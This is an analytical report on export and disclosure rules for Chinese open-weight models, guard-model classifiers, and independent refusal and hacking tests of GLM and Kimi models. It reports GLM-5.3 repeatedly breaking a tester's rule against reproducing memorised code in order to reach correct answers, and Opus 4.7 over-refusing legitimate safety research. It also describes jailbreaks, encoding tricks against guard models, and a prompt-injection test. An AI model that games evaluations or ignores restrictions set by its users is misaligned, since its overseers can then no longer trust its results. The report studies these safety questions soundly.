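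On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of controlled exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights and other core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on some measure of ability. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists four recent Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Qwen3.8. It also notes that the rankings could include safety performance, so a model might need a licence because it is among the world's safest.

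The treatment depends on how the technology leaves China. The table summarises the proposed treatment of a model above one of the thresholds, as the Ministry of Commerce explained it to reporters.

| What the company does with the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installs a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |
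| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic licence, almost immediate |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The proposal would therefore leave most open releases alone, but technologies on a separate list of prohibited exports are different. Law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) mentions automatic licences only for restricted technologies. The prohibited list includes AI that writes and disguises malicious code well enough to attack critical infrastructure. It is unclear how officials would apply this entry to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking.

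The proposal was open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect at once. Companies must register with the ministry before exporting any listed technology. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a guide by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), counts licensing a model's weights for use abroad as such an export. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week and completed their open releases. According to ChinaTalk, the form covers the recipient, the technology and its intended use. If that is right, registration gives officials another document about an open model without disclosing anything to the public.

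The draft may also lead companies to rush releases, leaving less time for safety tests. ChinaTalk sees a reason for them to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, because the controls do not cover technology that is already public.

Developers have started to restrict their own models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing them, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The proposed export ban only partly explains these restrictions. Two months before the proposal appeared, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. Alibaba also kept a top model closed earlier in the year, which Webster attributes to its interest in selling cloud services.

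### The European Union's duties and the open-source exemption

The European Union regulates the model itself as well as services built on it. Under its AI Act, anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market has duties, wherever the company is based, and offering a model for download counts. Since August 2025 a provider has had to do four things:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
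- give information to businesses that build on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used in training.

Of these, only the training summary must be made public. A company could give the authorities hundreds of pages of test results and publish only the summary.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely and the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The rationale is that such a release already makes a good deal public. But a developer can meet these conditions without reporting any safety tests, so the exemption removes the duty to document testing for models that developers cannot withdraw once the weights are public.

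In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission said that the AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover licences that restrict large users or require them to make separate commercial agreements. Z.ai's security review for very large providers of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's separate agreements for K3.1 Pro appear to be similar conditions, so both companies may have to provide the full documentation.

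A model loses the exemption entirely if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the Union. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, though the provider can contest it. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models adversarially, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

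ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold. At least a few Chinese models therefore probably fall under the strictest duties if their developers offer them in Europe. But the test results go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see at most a summary.

Companies can use the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed it. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the law. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included none of the four Chinese developers. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

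Signatories that develop models with systemic risk also promise to write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each such model. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. So Mistral, which never published the framework it promised at Seoul, could have to give the AI Office one that European users never see.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to restrict or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For an open model, the power to demand documents is probably more useful than a recall, which doesn't affect copies already downloaded. That power is easier to use against a company with offices and customers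 in Europe than against a start-up in Beijing that only uploads files.

### State laws in the United States

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a system card. Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train must release each new model with a public report on its intended uses and any restrictions. Those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and explain how far outside evaluators took part. These duties overlap with two items on the model-card checklist, dangerous capabilities and outside testing.

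New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach but gives developers less time to report safety incidents to the state. Illinois also has a frontier AI law.

California's law has no exception for foreign companies, but its threshold currently leaves out the Chinese developers. ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October 2026 no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations, and the largest had used about a fifth of that. Alibaba therefore has nothing to publish under the law, even though its revenue is far above 500 million dollars. This could change with the next generation of models. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba announced in September that it plans to build models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, though a model with many parameters can still need comparatively little computing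 power to train.

### How much of the documentation gap the rules explain

Legal requirements account for little of the extra length of the American cards. OpenAI published its card for gpt-oss in August 2025, before California's law existed. The European duties had begun three days earlier, but they did not require a public safety report. Meta's small Muse Glimmer is probably well below California's threshold, yet Meta documented its safety. Both companies seem to have published mainly by choice, although they may also have been preparing for rules they expected.

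Chinese law may explain somewhat more, though this is an inference from the rules and the developers have not said so. A company that must satisfy the internet regulator has a strong reason to spend its safety budget on the 31 listed risks, but no legal reason to publish the results. Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI may therefore know much more about how often their models refuse harmful requests than they report in their model cards.

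That could account for the missing refusal results and perhaps the missing descriptions of training data. It is a poor explanation for the lack of information on biological weapons, agent hijacking and outside testing, because the filing concentrates on other things. Chinese law also does not seem to prevent companies from publishing what they know, since DeepSeek did so for R1 in *Nature*.

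## Guard models: separate classifiers released alongside open models

A guard model is a separate classifier that reads a prompt or an answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can use one to replace some of the filters that a hosted service would provide. Alibaba's card for Qwen3.8 contains no refusal results, but in 2025 the company published Qwen3Guard, a family of free guard models. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have published similar models.

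### How a guard model checks a message

Suppose a school runs an open-weight model as a homework helper, and a pupil asks it how to get into a classmate's email account. The school's software first sends the question to the guard model, along with a list of harm categories such as violence, self-harm and illegal acts. The guard model labels the question "unsafe" and usually returns the category as well. The software then responds as the school has chosen, for example by blocking the question, showing a warning or alerting a teacher. If the question passes, the main model writes an answer, which the software can also send through the guard model before the pupil sees it.

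A guard model that checks questions stops harmful material early, while one that checks only answers lets the main model try to handle a risky question well. For example, a pupil who asks about overdoses may be worried about a friend, and a good answer could help. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports that in some internal tests checking questions prevented more violations than checking answers, but also made the whole system refuse more often.

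Some guard models return a score instead of a label. Mistral's Shieldstral answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as "Does this content promote violence?" The software takes the numbers that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as possible next words, which are higher for likelier words, and calculates

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If the guard model gives "yes" a logit of 3 and "no" a logit of 1, the score is 0.88. The software would flag this text at Mistral's default threshold of 0.5, but not if the host raised the threshold to 0.9. The host also decides what happens to flagged messages, since the guard model can't block anything by itself.

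### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Developers usually describe a guard model's accuracy with three figures. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low.

The following invented example applies one guard model to a typical test set (first column) and to one day on a public chatbot where one request in a thousand is harmful (second column). In both, the model flags 90 per cent of harmful messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones.

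| | Test set | Public chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 1,000 | 99,900 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 10 | 999 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 99% | 8% |
| F1 | 94% | 15% |

On the chatbot, about eleven of every twelve flagged requests are harmless. If the host blocks every flagged request, it turns away 999 honest users a day. Reviewing each request for one minute would take an employee 18 hours a day.

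Suppose the host raises the threshold and the guard model then flags only 60 of the harmful requests and 100 of the harmless ones. Precision rises to 38 per cent and F1 to 46 per cent, but 40 harmful requests now get through instead of 10. This is probably a good trade if the harmful requests are insults and a bad one if they are about making poison, but F1 is the same in both cases.

Published F1 scores come from test sets like the one in the first column, with a large share of harmful prompts. In one of Alibaba's test sets, for example, 862 of 1,412 prompts are harmful. Meta's card for Llama Guard 4 is more useful here because it gives a false alarm rate. On Meta's English test set, the model flagged 69 per cent of harmful answers and 11 per cent of harmless ones. At those rates, it would catch 69 harmful messages a day on the example chatbot and raise about 11,000 false alarms. Ordinary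 conversations are probably easier to judge than Meta's test set, so the real false alarm rate may be much lower, but a host would have to measure it on its own traffic to know.

### Qwen3Guard

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, all released under a licence that allows commercial use. Each size comes in two variants. Qwen3Guard-Gen judges a whole prompt or a finished answer, and Qwen3Guard-Stream checks an answer while the main model is still writing it.

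Both variants use three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. "Controversial" is for content that only some hosts would accept. A host can treat it as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To find controversial examples, the team trained a strict and a lenient classifier on half of its data and had them label the other half. The team labeled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed.

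Flagged content also gets one or more of these categories:

- violence, including how to make weapons;
- non-violent illegal acts, such as hacking;
- sexual content;
- personal information;
- suicide and self-harm;
- unethical acts, such as discrimination and insults;
- politically sensitive topics;
- copyright violation;
- jailbreaks, for prompts only.

The report defines politically sensitive topics fairly narrowly, as deliberate and demonstrably untrue claims about government actions, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public or harm society. But the instructions that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives with each message contain only the category's name, so what it flags depends on how the team labelled the training examples. Alibaba tested this category on PolST, a collection it describes as in-house, so outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the labels follow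 the narrow definition or the broader Chinese rules on political content. A foreign news site concerned about this could ignore political flags, since the guard model names the category with each flag.

#### Training data and languages

The team trained Qwen3Guard-Gen on 1.19 million examples, 27 per cent in Chinese and 22 per cent in English. Language models wrote many of the prompts, some in pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign. Models trained for safety rarely write harmful answers, so the team got those from base models without that training. Several Qwen models then labelled the data by vote, and the results matched a small set of human labels with an F1 above 90 per cent.

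Alibaba says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. The team translated its examples into 15 additional languages, so for most of the 119 the classifier relies largely on the underlying Qwen3 model's earlier training. It performs fairly well on harmful prompts in 30 less common languages, where the 8-billion-parameter version averaged an F1 of 83.9 in strict mode, compared with 92.1 in English.

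#### Checking an answer word by word

Most chatbots show an answer as the model writes it. A guard model that needs the finished text either delays the answer or catches a problem after the user has read it. The host could submit the unfinished answer every few words, but the guard model would have to reread everything each time, which takes a lot of compute for long answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream reads each token once and updates its label. It flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row, to avoid stopping the answer because of one odd word.

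Training the guard model required examples that mark the exact point where an answer turns harmful, and few exist. The team made them by cutting harmful answers off after each token and having several models continue the text. If at least 85 per cent of the continuations were harmful, and a large Qwen model also judged the text so far to be harmful, the team marked that token as the turning point. The second check matters because a model may continue a harmless opening with harmful text.

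Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in 813 answers, and Qwen3Guard-Stream first flagged harm in that sentence in about 86 per cent of them. It was slower with reasoning models, detecting the harmful content within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases. Its F1 score is roughly two points below that of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which can use the full context.

The team also connected it to a system that, after an alarm, deletes the most recent text and has the main model try again. With Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B as the main model, the share of safe answers to a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 47.5 to 85.7 per cent. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

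#### Results against rivals

Zhao and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen had an average F1 of 90.0 on seven English prompt datasets. The best competing model, PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, scored 87.0. Llama Guard 4 scored 75.9, and the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma scored 70.4.

But Alibaba calculated Qwen3Guard's average from whichever mode did better on each collection, while a host has to choose a mode before it knows which messages will arrive. In a single mode, Qwen3Guard averages 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose) on the same collections, slightly below PolyGuard. On English answers it still leads in strict mode, averaging 83.6 compared with 79.9 for the best rival, WildGuard.

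Qwen3Guard leads its best rival by 17 points on Chinese prompts, 85.1 to 68.4, but most of the difference comes from PolST, a set of political prompts. Rivals scored between 5.7 and 48.3 on PolST, presumably because their developers never trained them on Alibaba's definition of harmful political content. Without PolST, Qwen3Guard leads by about 5 points.

### Four Western guard models

Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and classifies text and images. Meta cut down its larger Llama 4 Scout model and trained the result as a classifier. It uses 14 harm categories, mostly from a standard list by MLCommons, an industry group. One covers "indiscriminate weapons" such as nerve gas and anthrax, which Alibaba's list doesn't separate from other violence. The elections category covers only false information about how, when and where to vote. Llama Guard 4 does worse outside English, flagging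 43 per cent of harmful answers across seven other languages, though it also raised fewer false alarms.

Google's 2024 ShieldGemma scores text. The newer ShieldGemma 2, with 4 billion parameters, classifies only images, so hosts still need the original to check chat messages.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead lets the host write its own policy, perhaps a page on what counts as harassment in an online game. The model reads the policy along with each message, reasons about it and gives a label. The host can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test that used several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3 per cent, compared with 32.5 for gpt-oss-120b, the model it is based on, and 43.2 for the much larger GPT-5 in its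 reasoning mode. Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI has not released, scored 52.2 per cent.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and needs a lot of compute because it reasons before it answers. In its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the messages that need a closer look. A host could do the same. This would also reduce the false alarms in the chatbot example, because the slower model could clear many of the 999 harmless requests.

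Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026, also lets the host set the rules, but as a single question. It has 3 billion parameters and answers with one word, so it is much faster. Mistral trained it on about 54 million examples. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team taught it to apply one rule at a time. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that they broke one rule but not a similar one. For example, a text might describe a kidnapping without physical violence. Shieldstral then had to answer "yes" to the question about kidnapping and "no" to the one about violence.

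The table compares the five guard models. The F1 scores come from the model card for Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* and are for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

| | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 4 | ShieldGemma | gpt-oss-safeguard | Shieldstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Alibaba | Meta | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
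| Parameters (billions) | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 12 | Up to 27 | About 20 or 120 | 3 |
| Reads | Text | Text and images | Text (ShieldGemma 2: images) | Text | Text and images |
| Rules | Nine fixed categories | 14 fixed categories | Host can adjust | Host's written policy | Host's yes-or-no question |
| Result | Safe, controversial or unsafe, with category | Safe or unsafe, with category | Score | Reasoning and label | Score |
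| F1, English prompts | 88.2 | 74.3 | 46.0 | 87.3 | 88.1 |
| F1, English answers | 79.6 | 66.8 | 34.5 | 80.7 | 80.4 |
| F1, answers in 17 languages | 78.1 | 54.6 | 31.8 | 80.0 | 78.3 |

### How far to trust the scores

Mistral ran these tests on its competitors, so its figures need checking. Alibaba tested two of the same rivals on the same collection of English prompts, WildGuardTest. Meta's Llama Guard 4 scored 73.0 in Alibaba's tests and 74.3 in Mistral's, while Google's ShieldGemma scored 54.2 and 46.0. Both Alibaba and Mistral benefit if Meta and Google look weak, but they worked separately and both ranked Llama Guard 4 above ShieldGemma.

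Qwen3Guard's scores depend on who did the testing. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, Alibaba reports 82.8 and Mistral 75.6. Alibaba used the better of the model's two modes, whereas Mistral averaged them. Mistral reports 84.1 for Shieldstral, which puts it 8.5 points ahead of Mistral's figure for Qwen3Guard but only 1.3 ahead of Alibaba's. A host would pick the mode that suits its users and keep it, which neither method reflects.

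Mistral reports some tests in which its own guard model, Shieldstral, scored lower than a rival. In a test of how well guard models follow unfamiliar rules, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1 and Shieldstral 91.3. On toxic prompts in 28 languages, gpt-oss-safeguard scored 83.9 and Shieldstral 70.3.

Meta declined to compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors, saying that they follow different safety policies. Meta has an interest in avoiding the comparison, since the model does badly in other companies' tests, but its reason has some merit. Llama Guard 4 is supposed to flag specialised medical or legal advice. If the people who labelled a test set considered such advice harmless, every such flag counts as a mistake. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem with WildGuard, whose judgements fitted one collection well but were much too strict for another. A low F1 score may therefore mean that a guard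 model is inaccurate, or only that its developer and the people who labelled the test set disagree about what is harmful. A host would do better to label a few hundred of its own messages and test the guard models on those.

All these tests use fairly short exchanges, and none covers the long technical sessions in which an AI agent looks for a flaw in a program and writes an attack. These sessions are the hardest case for a guard model, because a rule strict enough to stop a criminal would also stop an engineer paid to test the same program.

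Guard models are also language models, so attackers can try to fool them. An attacker might encode a request or write it in a different alphabet, which the guard model may miss but the main model still understands. Mistral warns that this makes Shieldstral less reliable, and Alibaba and Meta give similar warnings about their models. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard say "access granted" against the operator's instructions. The smaller version resisted in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. OpenAI tested the model as a chatbot, which is not its intended use, but the result is still a little worrying for a model meant to read hostile text.

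### What a published guard model adds

Neither Alibaba's nor Mistral's comparison includes a guard model from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. This suggests that the three have not published one, or at least none that their competitors take seriously. They may well have private classifiers. DeepSeek has a filtering system for its own service, and Chinese content rules give every company with a public chatbot a reason to build one.

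The five guard models in the table are separate downloads, so someone who installs gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3.8 gets answers straight from the main model. To add a guard model, the host has to install it, connect it to the chat software, choose the rules and a threshold, and pay for the extra computing. A bank or a school may be glad to do this, and a published guard model saves it from building its own, but a fraudster will leave the guard model out.

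A guard model can, however, have a lasting effect on the main model if the developer uses it in training. Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B by rewarding it whenever Qwen3Guard rated its answer safe. With reasoning mode off, the rival classifier WildGuard then rated all of the model's answers to the test prompts safe, but the model had refused 96.6 per cent of the prompts. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, WildGuard rated 98.1 per cent of the answers safe, up from 64.7 per cent before the training, and the refusal rate was 5.3 per cent. Alibaba's own, stricter judge rated 86.5 per cent safe. In one example, a user asked how to stage a relative's fatal fall as an accident, supposedly for a thriller. The retrained model gave general advice on writing suspense and left out the method.

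Unlike a separate guard model, this protection is included in the model download. The Qwen3.8 model card doesn't indicate whether Alibaba trained its flagship the same way.

The Qwen3.8 card is thin, but a lack of tools can hardly explain its missing refusal figures. Qwen3Guard marks whether an answer is a refusal about as accurately as WildGuard does, so Alibaba could have run a few thousand harmful prompts through Qwen3.8, counted the refusals automatically and published the rate. The company did much the same for Qwen3-4B, and reported a rather poor starting result.

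OpenAI documented both its main model and its guard model. It advises against using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but tested it as one in case people did so anyway. Mistral also has a guard model, but the refusal rates it reports for Mistral Large 4 cover only hacking. A company's guard model is therefore a poor indicator of how well the company documents its main model. It also doesn't help a customer choose between main models. A hospital could run Qwen3Guard in front of either Qwen3.8 or gpt-oss, but it would still need to know how each behaves when Qwen3Guard misses something.

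## Refusal of harmful requests in independent tests

When a guard model misses a harmful request, or the host hasn't installed one, refusal depends on the main model. Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot AI give no refusal rates for their own models in their model cards, so outsiders have to measure them. In the summer and autumn of 2026, two government institutes, a non-profit and a company that tests AI models' hacking skills examined models from Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Their results seem to conflict, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most harmful requests in one test and none in another.

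### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

CAISI (2026) measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability separately from how readily it agrees to hack. It completed the assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, and published it on 17 July. The year before, CAISI had criticized DeepSeek's models in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025).

To measure ability, CAISI used ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and a collection of difficult hacking puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3 per cent on the puzzles, compared with 48.4 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70.5 for GPT-5.5. CAISI combines scores like these using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the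 task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. On the scale in CAISI's charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that chance to about 91 per cent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.

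CAISI tested refusals with 30 single-message hacking requests, which it wrote and keeps private. They cover planning an attack, writing attack software, sabotage and getting past common defences. Attackers and defenders do much of the same hacking work, so CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. Refusing one is therefore unlikely to turn away an honest security engineer.

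Other AI models graded the answers and counted only full compliance. CAISI also checked how many relevant terms each answer contained, because a model can appear to comply without giving useful information. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which CAISI chose separately for each model. The jailbreak also tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, and so often less useful.

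CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model works as an agent and has up to 300 messages to turn a known flaw into a working attack. The score is the number of messages the model gets through before it refuses or a safeguard blocks it. GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of the ten tasks.

GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's private set of sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI graded whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was correct. A wrong answer therefore counts against a model as much as an equally detailed correct one, although it would be less useful to someone trying to grow a virus.

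### Why "refused most" and "refused none" can both be true

In August, SaferAI, an AI safety non-profit, published results for GLM-5.2 that seemed to contradict CAISI's. According to The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, the model refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability on these tasks.

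The two organisations seem to have tested different kinds of request. CAISI's 30 requests state a bad purpose. A benchmark task usually sets a technical goal, such as making a flawed program crash or run new code, and its wording does not show whether the person behind it is a criminal, a student or an engineer testing their own company's software. GLM-5.2 seems to have learned to detect malicious wording but not dangerous tasks. CAISI's results show the same pattern within a single assessment, and CAISI concludes that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks when a request is not openly malicious.

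This explanation is less certain for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused at least some sensitive questions, while SaferAI recorded no refusals. SaferAI's biology tasks were dual-use, so they probably resembled work a vaccine researcher might do, whereas CAISI chose its questions for their sensitivity.

The samples are also small. If GLM-5.2 refused a quarter of exploit tasks on average, it would still refuse none in a set of ten about 6 per cent of the time. But chance is unlikely to explain the lack of refusals, since SaferAI also saw none and UK AISI wrote that safeguards had largely not interfered with its own tests of the model.

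It isn't obvious that a model should refuse all such tasks. Opus 4.7's refusals stopped SaferAI, a safety organisation, from finishing legitimate research. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, and a model that refused all work on attacks would have been less help. Opus 4.7 protects better against a criminal who describes an attack as a technical exercise, but it also refuses some honest users. A closed service can reduce this problem by checking who its customers are and giving approved defenders more freedom. A developer of open weights has to choose one level of caution for everyone, and Z.ai seems to have chosen a low one for hacking tasks.

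### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

British and American government testers examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, soon after Moonshot AI launched it as a hosted service. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the promised release of the weights. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of new models, but according to The Next Web it reportedly covers only certain closed models so far. Government testing of an open model before its weights are released therefore seems to depend on the testers' own initiative.

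The testers gave Kimi K3 the 32-step simulated company network that UK AISI had used for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. If the average covers those ten attempts, the other nine averaged about step 15. The two most reliable closed models completed the attack in six and seven attempts out of ten.

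One success in ten may still matter, because an attacker can try more than once. UK AISI estimated that a run of the maximum length costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so ten attempts at similar prices would cost less than $1,000. However, the test network is easier to attack than a real one because it has no defenders, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way into the network.

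Kimi K3 also beat GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, but it did not achieve the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, in any of the 41 tasks. Arbitrary code execution lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The testers ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They call the assessment preliminary.

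They say much less about safeguards. They report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop its attempts, but they give no refusal rate and don't mention any plainly malicious requests like the 30 that CAISI put to GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 refused nearly all such requests in Mistral's later tests, so it probably behaves much like GLM-5.2.

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without any filters, so its tests covered only the model. Kimi K3 was still available only as a service when it was tested. If the testers used the version that ordinary customers get, any filters that Moonshot AI had placed around the model also failed to stop the attacks. But the company may have given them special access, in which case the result applies only to the model.

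### GLM-5.3: greater ability, no more refusals

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that CAISI considered it the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet and put it about four months behind the American frontier on its combined hacking benchmarks. That frontier included models available only to vetted users, so for an attacker without such access, GLM-5.3 may have been less than four months behind the best model available, or level with it.

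In April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made the jump in hacking skill that UK AISI described. CAISI's figure suggests that Z.ai had repeated much of that jump by August.

GLM-5.3 refused most of the openly harmful hacking requests in Mistral's tests. But when the company Irregular gave it longer tasks, it refused none.

In an earlier report, *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the company Irregular found that the model could handle individual steps of an attack with considerable skill, including reverse engineering and writing custom exploits. But on CyScenarioBench, a set of attacks in which each stage depends on the one before, it often stalled after scouting the target or making an early break-in, and it completed none of the scenarios. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on this set, although Irregular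 rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as similar to theirs.

GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result that Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes how, in those three, the model moved from a first foothold to other machines on the simulated network, repaired its own scripts when they failed and extracted the target data. CAISI and SaferAI had already found that GLM-5.2 did not refuse such work. The lack of refusals did relatively little harm when the model gave up halfway, but it does more now that the model can finish some scenarios.

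Irregular's other findings are a reason not to read too much into the scores. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had partly relied on code it remembered from training, which let it compare the altered program with the original. This would not help it find an unknown flaw in a program it had never seen. Closed models do this too, so it probably inflates all models' results on such tests.

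Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to write out code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer. Refusal tests don't catch this kind of failure, because the request is harmless and the model does what the user wants, though it breaks a rule the user set. Irregular considers this failure more worrying in a model that is also good at hacking, and recommends that companies check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access.

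At the end of September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but that Anthropic's researchers could weaken the model's refusals fairly easily without much loss of general ability. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps the weights of its own models private, so it has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, though it said its findings on the model's hacking ability broadly matched CAISI's, as Kumari notes.

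### Open weights against closed services

CAISI and SaferAI both found that American models refused harmful requests much more often than GLM-5.2, at least in some areas. The American models tested were closed, and the tests can't separate a model's own refusals from the filters its developer runs around it, so the results don't show that American companies train their models to be safer.

CAISI explains in an appendix that, for the safeguard tests, it accessed Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 through cloud services with the same filters the public gets, including any subject-specific classifiers the developer had switched on. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers and added no filters. The American models therefore had both model-level and system-level safeguards, while the Chinese models had only model-level safeguards.

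Suppose two models each refuse 60 of 100 harmful requests, but one runs behind a filter that blocks 30 of the other 40. A tester would find that the filtered service stopped 90 requests and the unfiltered model 60, and might credit the difference to better training, although the two models refuse equally often.

CAISI chose this set-up to test each model as people would actually use it, and nobody can add Anthropic's filters to a copy of GLM-5.2. This is the right comparison for judging which model a criminal would find most useful today. But it doesn't show which developer trained its model more carefully, a question that matters when comparing developers' safety work.

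CAISI ran its ability tests on versions of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off but trained refusals left in place, which gives some idea of how much the filters contribute. On ExploitBench, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1 per cent, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Mythos Preview 57.2, compared with 21.4 for GLM-5.2. A model that refused to write exploits would have scored close to zero. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 therefore did a good deal of exploit development despite their trained refusals, and this is the same kind of work that GLM-5.2 never refused.

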